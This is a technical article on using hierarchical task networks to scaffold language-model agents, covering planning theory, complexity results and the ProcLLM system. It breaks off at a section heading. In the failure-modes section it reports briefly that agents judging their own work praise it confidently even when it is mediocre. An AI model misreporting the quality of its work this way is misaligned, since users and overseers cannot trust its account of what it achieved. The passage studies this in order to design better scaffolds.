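# Hierarchical task networks as external scaffolds for language-model agents

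## Language-model agents and hierarchical task networks

A hierarchical task network (HTN) is a set of tasks, with methods for breaking larger tasks into smaller ones and constraints on the order of the smaller ones. HTNs come from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out a sequence of actions before carrying it out. Planning researchers have used them since the 1970s. A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. With tools attached, it can also search databases, edit files and book hotels, but it tends to lose track of jobs that take many steps. Some researchers now combine the two, hoping that the structure of a task network will help a language model complete longer jobs.

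### The agent loop

An LLM agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly. At each turn, the program assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for that call. It consists of the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs an action, such as a search for flights from Boston to Chicago on 3 May. The program runs the search, adds the result to the context as an observation, and calls the model again. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The loop usually ends when the model's output marks the task as finished, though developers often also set a maximum number of turns.

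The scaffold, which some engineers call a harness, is the program around the model. In its basic version, it only assembles the context, runs the model's actions and decides when to call the model again. The model retains nothing between calls except what is in the context, so the plan, the progress made and the user's original conditions must all remain there as the context grows with every turn.

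### How long tasks go wrong

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how task length affects agents' success. They built families of tasks that grow by adding subtasks, and collected more than 3,100 runs across four settings: websites, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robots. With GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, success held steady or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came almost immediately on the web tasks and later on the database and operating-system tasks. Both models date from 2025, and current ones would presumably handle longer tasks before success drops.

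Language models fail more often on longer problems partly because small errors compound when each step depends on the last. Compounding cannot be the only cause, because *seqBench* (2025), a test of sequential reasoning, found that first errors also come earlier in longer problems. A mistake at step 5 was substantially more likely when the problem had 80 steps than when it had 20.

Agents often fail because they lose track of what they were doing. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a study of web agents that succeeded 40–50% of the time on short versions of a task but less than 10% of the time when the same task was part of a longer history. The information they needed was still in the context, but mostly the agents had lost track of the objective and were stuck in unproductive loops. Wang and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent told to buy only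 new goods. It sets the right filter early but, after long navigation, puts a "Renewed" item in the cart.

Agents also take steps in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues list the case of a database agent that deletes the backup before the data transfer is complete, which leaves no way to recover when the migration fails. Agents omit steps too. In the *seqBench* tests, Llama-4 Maverick proposed mostly valid moves, but it left out more of the necessary ones as the required path grew longer.

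Agents also repeat actions. In *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025) observed the open-weight model GPT-oss-120b alternate between reading the file with the user's request and the file with the problem description until it ran out of turns, without writing notes on either. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) found substantially more repeated actions in failed runs than in successful ones. But repetition does not reliably indicate failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which examined agents that carry out investigations, found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Exploring involves some backtracking, so a scaffold that blocked every repeated action would block useful ones too.

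Finally, an agent may stop too soon. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work prematurely as it neared its context limit, so engineers changed their scaffold to compensate. The behaviour was gone when they moved to Claude Opus 4.5. Another cause of early stopping may be harder to fix. In a separate account of building long-running coding agents, Anthropic reports that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a human can see that it is mediocre. A loop that ends when the model declares success may therefore end before the work is good enough.

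It is hard to say how often each failure occurs, because Wang and colleagues had a language model label the failed runs and checked its labels against a human's on only 40 of them. Their finding that planning errors and forgetting come to dominate as tasks lengthen is plausible, but the reported shares are rough. They also doubt that stronger models alone will fix these failures, but early wrap-up disappeared between two versions of Claude, which is a reason for some caution about that doubt.

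### What a task network contains

According to Hsiao and colleagues, following a procedure requires tracking overall progress, maintaining changes of state from step to step, acting, and verifying that each step is finished before moving on. The basic agent loop leaves nearly all of this to the model. A task network records the procedure in a form that lets a program take over some of this work.

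Their example is booking a trip. An experienced traveller settles the flights first and then the hotel, whereas an LLM might reserve a restaurant at the destination before checking when the flight lands, and then have to backtrack. A slightly simplified version of their network looks like this:

```
book a trip
├── choose the outbound flight
│   ├── learn the flight-search tool
│   └── record a choice of flight
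├── choose the return flight
│   ├── learn the flight-search tool
│   └── record a choice of flight
└── choose the hotel
    ├── learn the hotel-search tool
    └── record a choice of hotel
```

"Book a trip" and the three tasks directly below it are compound tasks, which must be broken down before anyone can carry them out. The six entries at the ends of the branches are primitive tasks, which an agent can carry out directly.

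In classical planning, a primitive task is a single action, such as loading a package onto a truck, but in scaffolds for language models it can be a small job that takes several actions. For example, the primitive task of learning the flight-search tool requires the model to read the tool's documentation and then write a note on its inputs and outputs.

A method is a recipe for one compound task. In its simplest form, as Nau, Au and colleagues (2011), in *SHOP2*, define it, a method has three parts: the task it applies to, a precondition, and the subtasks that replace the task. The precondition is a condition on the state of the world that must hold before anyone may use the method. The tree above shows what happens when every compound task has just one method, and it contains an obvious waste, since the agent learns the flight-search tool twice. A second method for the return flight removes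 it:

| Method for "choose the return flight" | Precondition | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Start from nothing | The notes do not describe the flight-search tool | Learn the flight-search tool; record a choice of flight |
| Reuse the notes | The notes describe the flight-search tool | Record a choice of flight |

When the agent reaches the return flight, it has already written its notes on the tool, so only the method that reuses them applies, and the plan has five steps instead of six. Primitive tasks can also have preconditions. For example, "Record a choice of hotel" might require that the notes already include an arrival date.

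An ordering constraint requires one subtask to come before another. In the trip example, both flights come before the hotel because they determine which nights the traveller needs a room. A total order fixes the whole sequence: outbound flight, return flight, hotel. A partial order fixes only some of it, so it could require the hotel to come last but allow the flights to be settled in either order. *HDDL* (2019), which sets out a common language for writing such problems, uses the partial order as its general case. Hsiao and colleagues use total orders throughout.

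The planner starts with the single task "book a trip", finds a method whose precondition holds, and replaces the task with that method's subtasks. It does the same to each remaining compound task until the list contains only primitive ones. If more than one method applies, it picks one, and if that choice leads to a dead end, it can go back and try another.

### How this differs from a goal and from a to-do list

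Most work on automated planning starts from a goal. A goal-based planner receives descriptions of the present state and the desired end state, and a catalogue of actions with their preconditions and effects. It then searches for any sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the end state. For the trip, the end state would be a notes file containing two suitable flights and a suitable hotel. That goal does not specify that the flights come first. If the order matters, someone has to build it into the preconditions of the actions. Otherwise, a plan that settles the hotel first is equally valid.

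An HTN planner receives a set of tasks to accomplish "instead of a goal formula" (Nau and colleagues). *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) formally defines a solution as one that is executable and comes from decomposing those tasks. A sequence of actions that reaches the right end state but cannot be derived using the planner's methods is not a solution.

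The restriction makes the search much smaller, because the planner considers only the routes that the methods allow. Nau and colleagues report that planners with such hand-written knowledge have quickly solved problems orders of magnitude more complicated than those that fully automated planners typically solve. However, the planner depends on people to write that knowledge correctly. At a planning competition in 2000, the team behind one HTN planner made mistakes in writing up two of the problem domains, so the planner produced wrong plans and the judges disqualified it from both. According to Georgievski and Aiello, a dispute followed over whether supplying a planner with so much knowledge was cheating. That objection matters little to someone who just wants a trip booked correctly. Methods generally describe the "standard operating procedures" of a domain, as Nau and colleagues put it,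 and many organisations already have those in writing.

A plain to-do list also records what someone knows about a job, and agent developers use such lists. In one of Anthropic's earlier scaffolds, an agent turned a product specification into a list of tasks and a coding agent worked through it one feature at a time. A list for the trip, "outbound flight, return flight, hotel", would give the parts and their order, which may be all a simple job needs. But it would include no alternative way to book the return flight and no condition that delays the hotel booking until there is an arrival date. If an item can't be done as written, the agent has to improvise.

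In practice, a task network can differ little from a list. The methods that Hsiao and colleagues ran have no preconditions, and their program takes the first method that matches the task's name. This is close to a nested checklist, except that a program steps through it in order.

### Origins

The idea goes back to *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975), which represented a plan as a partial ordering of actions. Sacerdoti's planner, NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies), guided an apprentice mechanic through jobs such as assembling an air compressor. It broke the job into steps, and the apprentice indicated which of them he could perform (Tate, 1976). NOAH could not undo its choices, so it could not solve some problems. *Generating Project Networks* (Tate, 1977) presented NONLIN, a planner that kept the alternatives so that it could return to them. *SHOP* (Nau, Cao and colleagues,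 1999) later introduced a simpler design that plans steps in the order the agent will execute them, so that the current state is available at every point.

### Two ways to join them

NOAH held the plan and the apprentice did the work. One of the two ways to combine a task network with a language model is to put the model in the apprentice's place, so that the network directs it. The scaffold moves through the task tree and gives the model one primitive task at a time, as Hsiao and colleagues' ProcLLM does. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code determines the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. This kind of scaffold is a workflow between tasks and an agent within each task.

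The other way is for an ordinary HTN planner to stay in control and call the model when needed. ChatHTN (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) breaks tasks down with the methods in its library and queries ChatGPT only when none of them works. The model's answer is a piece of a plan, which the planner still has to test, whereas in ProcLLM the model's answer is an action that the scaffold carries out.

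## What planning theory says about decomposition and ordering

Planning researchers precisely defined task networks in the 1990s, which let them prove what a network can express, how hard it is to find a plan with one, and how hard it is to check a plan against one. Most of these results depend on how strictly the network orders its tasks, which anyone building a scaffold also has to decide.

### The formal problem

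An HTN problem consists of an initial state, an initial task network, a set of actions and a set of methods.

A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, such as "the traveller is in Boston". Each action has a precondition, which is the set of facts that must be true before the action is possible, as well as a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. Action *a* is possible in state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. It leads to the new state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), which is *s* with the deleted facts taken out and the added facts then put in. Flying from Boston to Chicago deletes "the traveller is in Boston" and adds "the traveller is in Chicago".

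A task network is a triple (*T*, ≺, α). *T* is a set of identifiers, one for each task. The relation ≺ specifies the ordering constraints, and α maps each identifier to a task name. The identifiers allow the same task to appear twice, as when a traveller needs hotels in two cities.

When a method's subtasks replace a compound task, they keep their own order and inherit that task's position. If both flights had to come before "choose the hotel", they now have to come before every subtask of choosing the hotel.

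A solution is a sequence of actions that the methods can produce from the initial network, with no compound tasks left and each action's precondition true when that action is executed.

*Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) gives a formal definition of HTN planning that much later work builds on. Under this definition, whoever writes the methods can require a fact to hold before a task, after it, or throughout the interval between two tasks. The paper also gives several examples of how tasks differ from goals. Someone who buys a house achieves the goal of having a house but has not performed the task of building one. A round trip to New York is hard to state as a goal because the traveller ends up where they began. Given only the goal of being in New York, a planner might have a traveller without a driving licence take lessons and drive there. Whoever writes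 the driving method can prevent this by making a licence a precondition.

### SHOP's search on the trip example

SHOP, the 1999 planner that works through steps in the order of execution, accepts only totally ordered tasks, so its task network is simply a list. The procedure is short:

1. If the list is empty, return the plan.
2. Otherwise, take the first task on the list.
3. If the task is primitive and its precondition holds in the current state, add the action to the plan, update the state and remove the task from the list.
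4. If the task is compound, choose a method whose precondition holds in the current state, and put its subtasks at the front of the list in place of the task.
5. If nothing applies, go back to the most recent choice that still has an untried alternative, restore the state and the list as they were then, and take the alternative.

The planner searches depth-first, following one choice as far as it can before trying another. Almost all the HTN planners that Georgievski and Aiello surveyed search this way.

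Suppose that the traveller has $600 and no airline voucher, and that the planner has these methods for the three parts of the trip:

| Task | Method | Precondition | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the outbound flight | Redeem a voucher | The traveller holds a voucher | $0 |
| Choose the outbound flight | Fly nonstop | At least $300 left | $300 |
| Choose the outbound flight | Fly with a connection | At least $180 left | $180 |
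| Choose the return flight | Fly back | At least $200 left | $200 |
| Choose the hotel | Stay downtown | At least $180 left | $180 |

The planner tries the methods from top to bottom. Leaving out the individual reservation actions, the search runs as follows:

| Step | First task on the list | What the planner does | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a trip | Replaces it with the three tasks above | $600 |
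| 2 | Choose the outbound flight | Rejects the voucher method, takes the nonstop flight | $300 |
| 3 | Choose the return flight | Takes the only return flight | $100 |
| 4 | Choose the hotel | Finds no method that applies, and backtracks | $100 |
| 5 | Choose the outbound flight | Restores the state before step 2, takes the connecting flight | $420 |
| 6 | Choose the return flight | Takes the only return flight | $220 |
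| 7 | Choose the hotel | Takes the downtown hotel | $40 |

Trying the voucher method takes almost no work, because the planner rejects it as soon as it checks the precondition. Flying nonstop is a mistake that wastes more work, because it looks fine at step 2 and the problem appears only at step 4. The planner then has to backtrack past the return flight, where it has no alternative, to the outbound flight.

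The planner works on a description of the world and buys nothing, so it can put $300 back by restoring an earlier description. A program that has already paid for the nonstop flight cannot recover the money this way, so failures during real execution are a separate problem.

Trying the cheapest flight first would have avoided the backtracking in this example. SHOP2, SHOP's successor, has a feature that sorts alternatives this way. Nau and colleagues used this feature extensively in competition and report satisfactory plans even on the largest problems, though such a greedy choice does not guarantee the best plan.

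Step 4 also shows why it helps to plan in execution order. By the time the planner reaches the hotel, it has applied every earlier action to the state, so it has an exact balance to compare with the price. If it had started with the hotel, it would have had to reason about every balance the flights might leave. Nau and colleagues credit this design for much of what SHOP2's preconditions can contain, including arithmetic and calls to outside programs. In the competition, for example, SHOP2 called a library of graph algorithms to find shortest paths. A scaffold that carries out each task before planning the next has the same advantage, as long as it can read the state of the world at that point.

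### Total and partial order

Adding a restaurant booking gives the trip four tasks, which can be done in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders if there are no constraints. If both flights must come before the hotel and the restaurant, the flights can be ordered in two ways and the other two tasks in two ways, so 4 orders remain. A total order allows only one of the 24.

The remaining freedom in ordering allows tasks to run in parallel. Neither flight search needs the other's result, so a program can run both at the same time, then settle the hotel and the restaurant in parallel. If each task takes a minute, the job takes two minutes instead of four. SHOP2 can keep track of such savings. In one of its competition domains, about flying passengers between cities, all passengers could board at the same time while the plane refueled, so the second passenger's boarding added no time to the plan.

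Partial order also allows a planner to interleave the subtasks of different tasks. Suppose two passengers want to take the same route. A planner that must finish transporting one passenger before starting on the other needs two flights, but a planner that interleaves the subtasks can board both passengers on one flight. SHOP cannot interleave subtasks. Nau and colleagues report experiments in which SHOP2, which can, planned more efficiently than SHOP from simpler domain descriptions.

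But leaving the order open is not always more efficient. In *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning*, Minton, Bresina and Drummond studied a total-order and a partial-order planner built to be directly comparable, and concluded that any advantage of partial order can depend critically on the search strategy and the structure of the search space.

Interleaving also creates a gap between checking a condition and relying on it. Suppose the planner confirms that $180 is left for the hotel, then pays a $60 deposit on an unrelated restaurant booking before it reserves the room. There may no longer be enough money for the hotel.

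*But It Was True When I Checked* (Oates, 2026) gives an example in which a robot must ship an order while separate maintenance work closes the loading bay and later reopens it. The shipping method has the precondition that the bay is open. The two jobs have five actions in total, which can run in 30 orders. HDDL, the standard language for writing HTN problems, lets the precondition be checked at any time before the method's first action. Under that rule all 30 orders are valid, including some in which the robot ships through a closed bay. SHOP2 requires the precondition to hold immediately before the method's first action, which leaves 19 valid orders. The same file can therefore permit different plans depending on the planner.

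This discrepancy disappears under total order, because no unrelated action can come between the check and the method's first action. For partial order, Oates shows how to translate SHOP2's stricter rule into networks that any standard planner can handle. The translation adds two facts that work as a lock. Checking a precondition closes the lock, and only the method's own first action can open it. A scaffold that runs tasks in parallel needs a similar lock, or must repeat the check just before it acts.

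### What a network can express, and the price of that

HTN planning is traditionally compared with STRIPS-style planning, named after a 1971 planner. STRIPS-style planning uses actions like those defined above, but plans toward a goal without methods. Erol and colleagues proved that HTN planning is strictly more expressive, meaning that every STRIPS problem has an HTN version with exactly the same plans, but some HTN problems have no such STRIPS version.

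Turning a STRIPS problem into an HTN is easy. The author creates a single compound task, writes a method for each action of the form "do this action, then do the compound task again", and adds a method for stopping. The network then generates every possible sequence of actions, and a final constraint requires the goal to hold.

The reverse translation fails because methods can nest. For example, a courier task might have two methods. One is "pick up a parcel, do the courier task again, hand over a parcel", and the other is "do nothing". The resulting plans contain any number of pickups followed by the same number of handovers. A STRIPS problem has only a fixed, finite set of facts to keep count with, so it cannot represent this set of plans when the number of parcels has no limit. If the courier never carries more than 20 parcels, a STRIPS author can add enough facts to keep count. In practice,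 the theorem often means that a STRIPS version is possible but much longer and clumsier.

The extra expressiveness makes planning harder. Erol and colleagues also proved that no program can decide, for every HTN problem, whether a plan exists. The problem is semi-decidable, meaning that a sufficiently systematic search will eventually find a plan if there is one, but may run forever if there is none. STRIPS planning without function symbols is decidable because there are finitely many states and a planner never needs to visit the same one twice on the way to a goal, whereas an HTN task may require passing through the same state many times.

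The proof uses two compound tasks whose methods work like the rules of two grammars, each generating strings of letters. One task's actions write letters and the other's read them, and a flag makes the two take turns. A plan exists only if both grammars can generate the same string, and whether they can was already known to be undecidable in general. Every method in the proof is totally ordered. The undecidability comes from the initial task network, which lets the two tasks interleave, so totally ordering each method is not enough to make planning decidable.

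If the methods and the initial tasks are all totally ordered, plan existence becomes decidable. Each task then affects the others only through the states in which it starts and ends. A planner can therefore build a finite, though possibly enormous, table recording whether each task can lead from one state to another, for every pair of states.

Banning recursion, so that no task can reappear among its own subtasks at any depth, also makes the problem decidable. If every method has at most four subtasks and the hierarchy is three levels deep, one initial task can produce at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 actions, so an exhaustive search must end.

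In *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* (2015), Alford, Bercher and Aha worked out the exact worst-case cost for combinations of these restrictions. For methods without variables, the results are:

| Where recursion may occur | Total order | Partial order |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | PSPACE | NEXPTIME |
| Only through a method's last subtask | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Anywhere | EXPTIME | Semi-decidable |

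PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Deciding whether a STRIPS problem without variables has a plan is among the hardest in this class. EXPTIME allows exponential running time, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. NEXPTIME contains the problems that an idealised machine, which always guesses the right choice, can solve in exponential time. Variables let an author write one method for all flights instead of one for each, but they typically add another exponential to the time or memory required.

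Some restrictions make the problem decidable but still unmanageable. In *Computational Complexity of Planning for Recursive Primitive Task Networks*, Zhang and Bercher describe a recent result for networks that contain at most one compound task at a time. A planner can always determine whether a plan exists, but the computation required in the worst case grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

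These are all worst cases, and a totally ordered trip network with five methods is far from them. They matter more when a network combines partial order with recursive methods, perhaps ones that a program generated. The planner is then not guaranteed to detect that a request is impossible, so it is wise to limit its depth or running time.

### Checking a plan against the hierarchy

To check a STRIPS plan, a program steps through the actions in order, confirming that each is possible and that the goal holds at the end. Checking an HTN plan also requires showing that the methods could have produced it. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, proved that this is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. It stays NP-complete even when the action sequence is already known to be executable, and even when the actions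 have no preconditions or effects.

The hard part is working out which action belongs to which task. If an agent read the same tool's documentation twice, the record alone may not show which reading was for the flight and which was for the hotel. With many such ambiguities, the checker may have to try a huge number of assignments before finding one that fits.

Total order also makes checking a plan easier. With totally ordered methods and a single initial task, checking takes only polynomial time, because it amounts to parsing a sentence with a grammar. But *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025) shows that this is true only after each method with variables is written out as a separate method for every concrete case, which can produce an unmanageably large file. Checking a plan directly against the compact version is PSPACE-complete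 when every method has at least one subtask and EXPTIME-complete when methods may be empty, whether or not the methods are totally ordered.

A scaffold can largely avoid this problem by logging the method it chose for each task and the task each action served, so that the checker does not have to guess them. This check establishes only that the agent followed the procedure. Verifiers have to determine whether each subtask had its intended result.

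### Outlines that cannot be completed

A hierarchy can greatly reduce search by letting a planner settle the outline of a plan before the details. Suppose a plan has nine actions and the planner has three options at each point. Searching directly means considering up to 3⁹ = 19,683 sequences. If the planner instead finds a three-step outline first, that takes at most 3³ = 27 attempts. Expanding each step into three actions takes at most another 3 × 27 = 81, for a total of 108.

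This calculation assumes that the planner can fill in any outline it finds. Bacchus and Yang (1991) named this assumption in *The Downward Refinement Property*. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a problem has a detailed solution, every abstract solution to it can be completed in detail without being changed.

The trip example violates it. Suppose a planner draws up outlines without looking at prices. "Fly nonstop, fly back, stay downtown" is a valid outline, but the trip costs $680 and the traveller has $600. A detailed solution exists, because the trip costs $560 with a connecting flight. But the planner cannot reach it by changing the details of the nonstop outline, because there is only one return flight and one hotel. It has to choose another outline, and any work it did on the details is lost.

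In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang call the downward refinement property a strong requirement that hierarchies seldom meet in practice. They model the usual situation by giving each abstract solution a probability of being refinable. When the probability is 1, the planner never has to backtrack between levels. As it falls, the planner may have to try many abstract solutions before it can refine one. In experiments with two planners, a hierarchy made search more efficient only when most abstract solutions could be refined, and sometimes made it less efficient than using no hierarchy.

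The savings also depend on the steps in the outline being independent. If all three steps in the nine-action example affect one another, the planner has to expand them together and consider all 19,683 sequences again. The flights and the hotel, for example, affect each other because they share a budget.

Bacchus and Yang studied hierarchies that create abstract problems by dropping preconditions rather than by using methods to break down tasks, so their figures do not transfer directly to HTNs. Their reasoning still applies, and it suggests moving the constraint that causes trouble further up the hierarchy. If the nonstop method required $680, enough for that flight, the return flight and the hotel, the planner would reject it at step 2 and never backtrack. But whoever writes the outbound-flight method would then have to know what hotels cost.

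### Coverage and the cost of writing methods

Hand-written methods appeal to scaffold designers mainly because they eliminate so much search. In the 2002 International Planning Competition, SHOP2 solved 899 of 904 problems, more than any of the other 13 planners. TLPlan solved 894 using the opposite kind of knowledge, rules about which states to avoid. Both did far better than the fully automated planners. But these results reflect the work of the people who wrote that knowledge as well as the planners themselves. Nau and colleagues write that they "spent a great deal of effort crafting the methods used in the competition".

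Methods do not eliminate search. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the planner that won the first HTN competition in 2020 used no heuristic (an estimate of how much work remains). By 2023, planners with heuristics won every total-order track. Meneguzzi and colleagues had nine language models write heuristics as Python code and tested them on 180 problems. A setup fixed in advance solved more problems than either of two standard heuristics in the same planner. The problems already included methods, and the models' heuristics helped a conventional planner choose among them.

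The corresponding weakness of methods is that an HTN planner can find only the plans they cover. If a traveller wants to bring a dog and no method mentions pets, the planner will not find a plan that includes the dog, even if the airline's booking tool has an option for one. A variant called task insertion lets the planner add actions from outside the hierarchy. As Alford, Bercher and Aha note in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, the designer then needs to specify the hierarchy only partially. But the planner may also insert actions that the designer left out on purpose, so methods provide less control.

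Complete coverage requires someone to write all the methods. Researchers call this the knowledge-engineering bottleneck. Experts know how to do the job, but putting what they know into a form a program can use takes time, skill and testing. After competition judges disqualified the planner SHOP in 2000, its developers wrote a program that translates standard action descriptions into SHOP2's format. The translation gave them a correct starting point, but they still had to add by hand the knowledge that made planning efficient.

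How hard methods are to write depends on the job. The SHOP2 team also contributed a domain about transporting goods to the 2002 competition. They found it relatively straightforward to write as an HTN, but putting it into the standard goal-based language for the other competitors took several months. Where people already think of a job as a procedure, methods may be the easiest way to write it down. But SHOP2's methods are specific to a domain, even though its planning engine is not, so each new kind of job needs new methods written by hand unless a program can learn or generate them.

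## How a task network drives a language model step by step

Hsiao and colleagues built ProcLLM at the US Naval Research Laboratory and published its prompts, its networks and part of its code, so readers can follow how the network directs the model at each step. ProcLLM's methods are mostly short English phrases, because a language model reads them and carries them out. Classical planners, by contrast, need methods in a formal language because a program has to compute with every precondition and effect.

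### The task library

ProcLLM keeps its methods in a JSON file, a plain-text format for structured data. The entry for the outbound flight, slightly shortened and reworded, looks like this:

```
{
  "task": "choose a departing flight",
  "subtasks": ["understand flights tool"],
  "effect": "notes give the number and cost of a suitable flight",
  "effect_files": ["notes", "problem specification", "request"]
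}
```

The effect describes in plain language what must be true when the task is finished. The effect files are those a checker must read to find out whether it is true. An effect here is more like a small goal attached to each task than an effect in classical planning.

The trip network shown earlier follows a simplified illustration from the paper. The network that Hsiao and colleagues actually ran has eight tasks:

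```
process user request
├── take notes on the request
│   └── take notes on the problem specification
├── choose a departing flight
│   └── understand the flights tool
├── choose a returning flight
└── choose an accommodation
    └── understand the accommodation tool
```

The model works on a task's subtasks first and then on the task itself. "Choose a departing flight" has only one subtask, which is to learn how the search tool works. The model chooses the flight afterwards, when it returns to the parent task. Similarly, it writes the final answer while working on "process user request", after everything below it is done. SHOP, by contrast, replaces a compound task with its subtasks instead of keeping it to work on later.

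### Files and actions

The model works in a folder of text files. It can read the user's request, a specification of the problem and the answer format, and a description of the available tools. It can read and change three other files: its notes, its answer, and a Python script called `solver.py`. The environment runs the script after every revision and saves the printed output to a file.

The model has four actions: it can read a file, write a file (replacing its contents), append text to a file, or ask the program to verify that the current task is finished. It has no action for searching flights, so it writes a script that queries the flight database. Most agents receive a fixed set of tools, but Hsiao and colleagues preferred code because the model can build tool calls into a larger algorithm, such as a loop that filters the results.

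Each reply from the model must contain an observation about the current situation, a thought about what to do next, and one action. The program executes the action and calls the model again. It allows 100 of these cycles for the whole job.

### What each model call contains

The program assembles a new context for every call. Hsiao and colleagues write this as a function of three things:

*C*ₐ = *A*ₐ(*s*, trace, κ)

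*C*ₐ is the context for the acting model, *s* is the current state of the files, the trace is the result of the last action, and κ is the current task. In practice, the context consists of:

- standing instructions, including the list of files and actions
- the full contents of the notes
- the model's last response
- the names of the last ten commands, without their results
- the output of the last command
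- the current task and its effect.

The notes are therefore the model's only lasting memory of what it has read. If the model reads the request and then the tool description, the request is gone from the next context unless the model has copied it into the notes. According to the paper's main text, reading a file copies it into the notes, but according to the prompt, the model must take notes itself or lose the information. The prompt's account fits the behaviour better, since GPT-oss-120b could hardly have got stuck rereading the same two files if each reading had gone into its notes automatically.

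When the model asks for a check, the program calls a second model with a different context:

*C*ᵥ = *A*ᵥ(*s*, κ)

The checking model's context contains checking instructions, the task's effect and the contents of its effect files. It leaves out the acting model's reasoning and any other files. Hsiao and colleagues say that this makes the checks more consistent and means smaller models don't have to process a long context. The checking model analyses the files and gives a verdict, and the program searches its reply for the words "PASS: TRUE". To score the experiments, Hsiao and colleagues used test programs written by people.

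### The main loop

The program keeps the unfinished tasks on a stack, which is a list where it adds and removes items only at the top. With one repair, explained below, the procedure is:

1. Put "process user request" on the stack. If the top task has subtasks, put them above it in order, and repeat until the top task has none.
2. Assemble the acting model's context for the top task, and get one action from the model.
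3. If the action is to read, write or append, carry it out. If it changed `solver.py`, run the script. The result goes into the next context.
4. If the action is to verify, call the checking model. If the task passes, remove it from the stack and expand the new top task as in step 1. If it fails, leave the stack alone and put the checker's feedback into the next context.
5. Return to step 2, unless the stack is empty or the model has used its 100 cycles.

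When a check fails, the program stays on the same task instead of returning to an earlier one, and the model can try again with the feedback. The only limit on cycles is for the whole job, so a single stuck task can use up all the remaining cycles.

### Ten cycles of booking a trip

Hsiao and colleagues print the full context from the middle of one run. A solo traveller wants to go from Detroit to San Diego on 5–7 March 2022 with a budget of $3,000. The context lists the model's last ten commands, and the network shows which task each command belonged to. The table starts after the model finishes its notes on the problem specification. In the stack column, "answer" stands for "process user request", and the top task is listed first.

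| Cycle | Stack | New in the context | Model's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request notes, outbound flight, return flight, hotel, answer | Feedback on the specification notes | Read the request |
| 2 | request notes, outbound flight, return flight, hotel, answer | The text of the request | Append the cities, dates and budget to the notes |
| 3 | request notes, outbound flight, return flight, hotel, answer | The updated notes | Verify |
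| 4 | flight tool, outbound flight, return flight, hotel, answer | Feedback on the request notes | Read the tool description |
| 5 | flight tool, outbound flight, return flight, hotel, answer | The tool description | Append the search tool's inputs and outputs to the notes |
| 6 | flight tool, outbound flight, return flight, hotel, answer | The updated notes | Verify |
| 7 | outbound flight, return flight, hotel, answer | Feedback on the tool notes | Read `solver.py` |
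| 8 | outbound flight, return flight, hotel, answer | The contents of `solver.py` | Read the tool description again |
| 9 | outbound flight, return flight, hotel, answer | The tool description | Write a flight search to `solver.py` |
| 10 | outbound flight, return flight, hotel, answer | The script and its output: flight F3528556 for $720 | Read the output file |

After the check in cycle 3, the program removes "request notes", which brings the outbound flight to the top. Its entry lists a subtask, so the program adds "flight tool" above it. After the check in cycle 6, the outbound flight is on top again, and this time the model works on it directly.

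In cycle 8 the model rereads a file it first read in cycle 4, apparently because of how the effect for "flight tool" is worded. The effect requires the notes to cover the tool's inputs and outputs. The model recorded those, and the check passed, but to write a script it also needed to know how to import the tool, which its notes left out. In the network for another benchmark, which involves choosing recipes, the corresponding effect does require the import path. So whoever writes an effect also decides what the model will keep in its notes.

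Cycle 10 is unnecessary because the script's output is already in the context, but the model still has to append the flight's number and price to its notes and ask for another check. Then the return flight comes to the top. It has no subtask for learning the tool because the notes already explain how to use it. An HTN planner could skip that subtask by using a precondition, as in the earlier example with two methods for the return flight. Here the network's author left it out, knowing that the outbound flight would always come first.

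### A gap in the printed algorithm

A program that followed the paper's pseudocode literally would never finish this job. The expansion routine looks up the top task and puts its subtasks in front of it, but doesn't remove or mark the parent. Once the model has learned the flight tool, the outbound flight is on top of the stack again. The routine finds the same subtask and puts "flight tool" back on the stack, so the model would learn the tool over and over without choosing a flight.

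The routine fails even earlier on tasks without subtasks. These tasks also have library entries, because the checker needs their effects. The routine finds the entry, adds nothing to the stack and calls itself indefinitely.

Removing the parent, as SHOP does, would end the loop but break this network. The model chooses the outbound flight while working on the parent, so removing it would remove the choice. Removing "process user request" would mean that no task asks the model to write the answer. A working version has to keep the parent and record that it has already been expanded:

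```
while the top task has subtasks and is not marked "expanded":
    mark it "expanded"
    put its subtasks above it, in order
```

The program that Hsiao and colleagues ran evidently kept some such record, since the run above got past this point. Their published checking code adds each finished task to a set before removing it from the stack, and the expansion routine could use that set to skip finished subtasks. If the set stores only task names, however, the program can't distinguish two instances of the same task. On a trip with two stops, it would treat the second "choose an accommodation" as finished as soon as the first one was. The identifiers in formal task networks prevent this. *HyperAgent* (2026), which describes another scaffold for agents that use tools, explicitly includes each subtask's status in the agent's state, along with the execution history and the values obtained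 so far.

### What the model still decides

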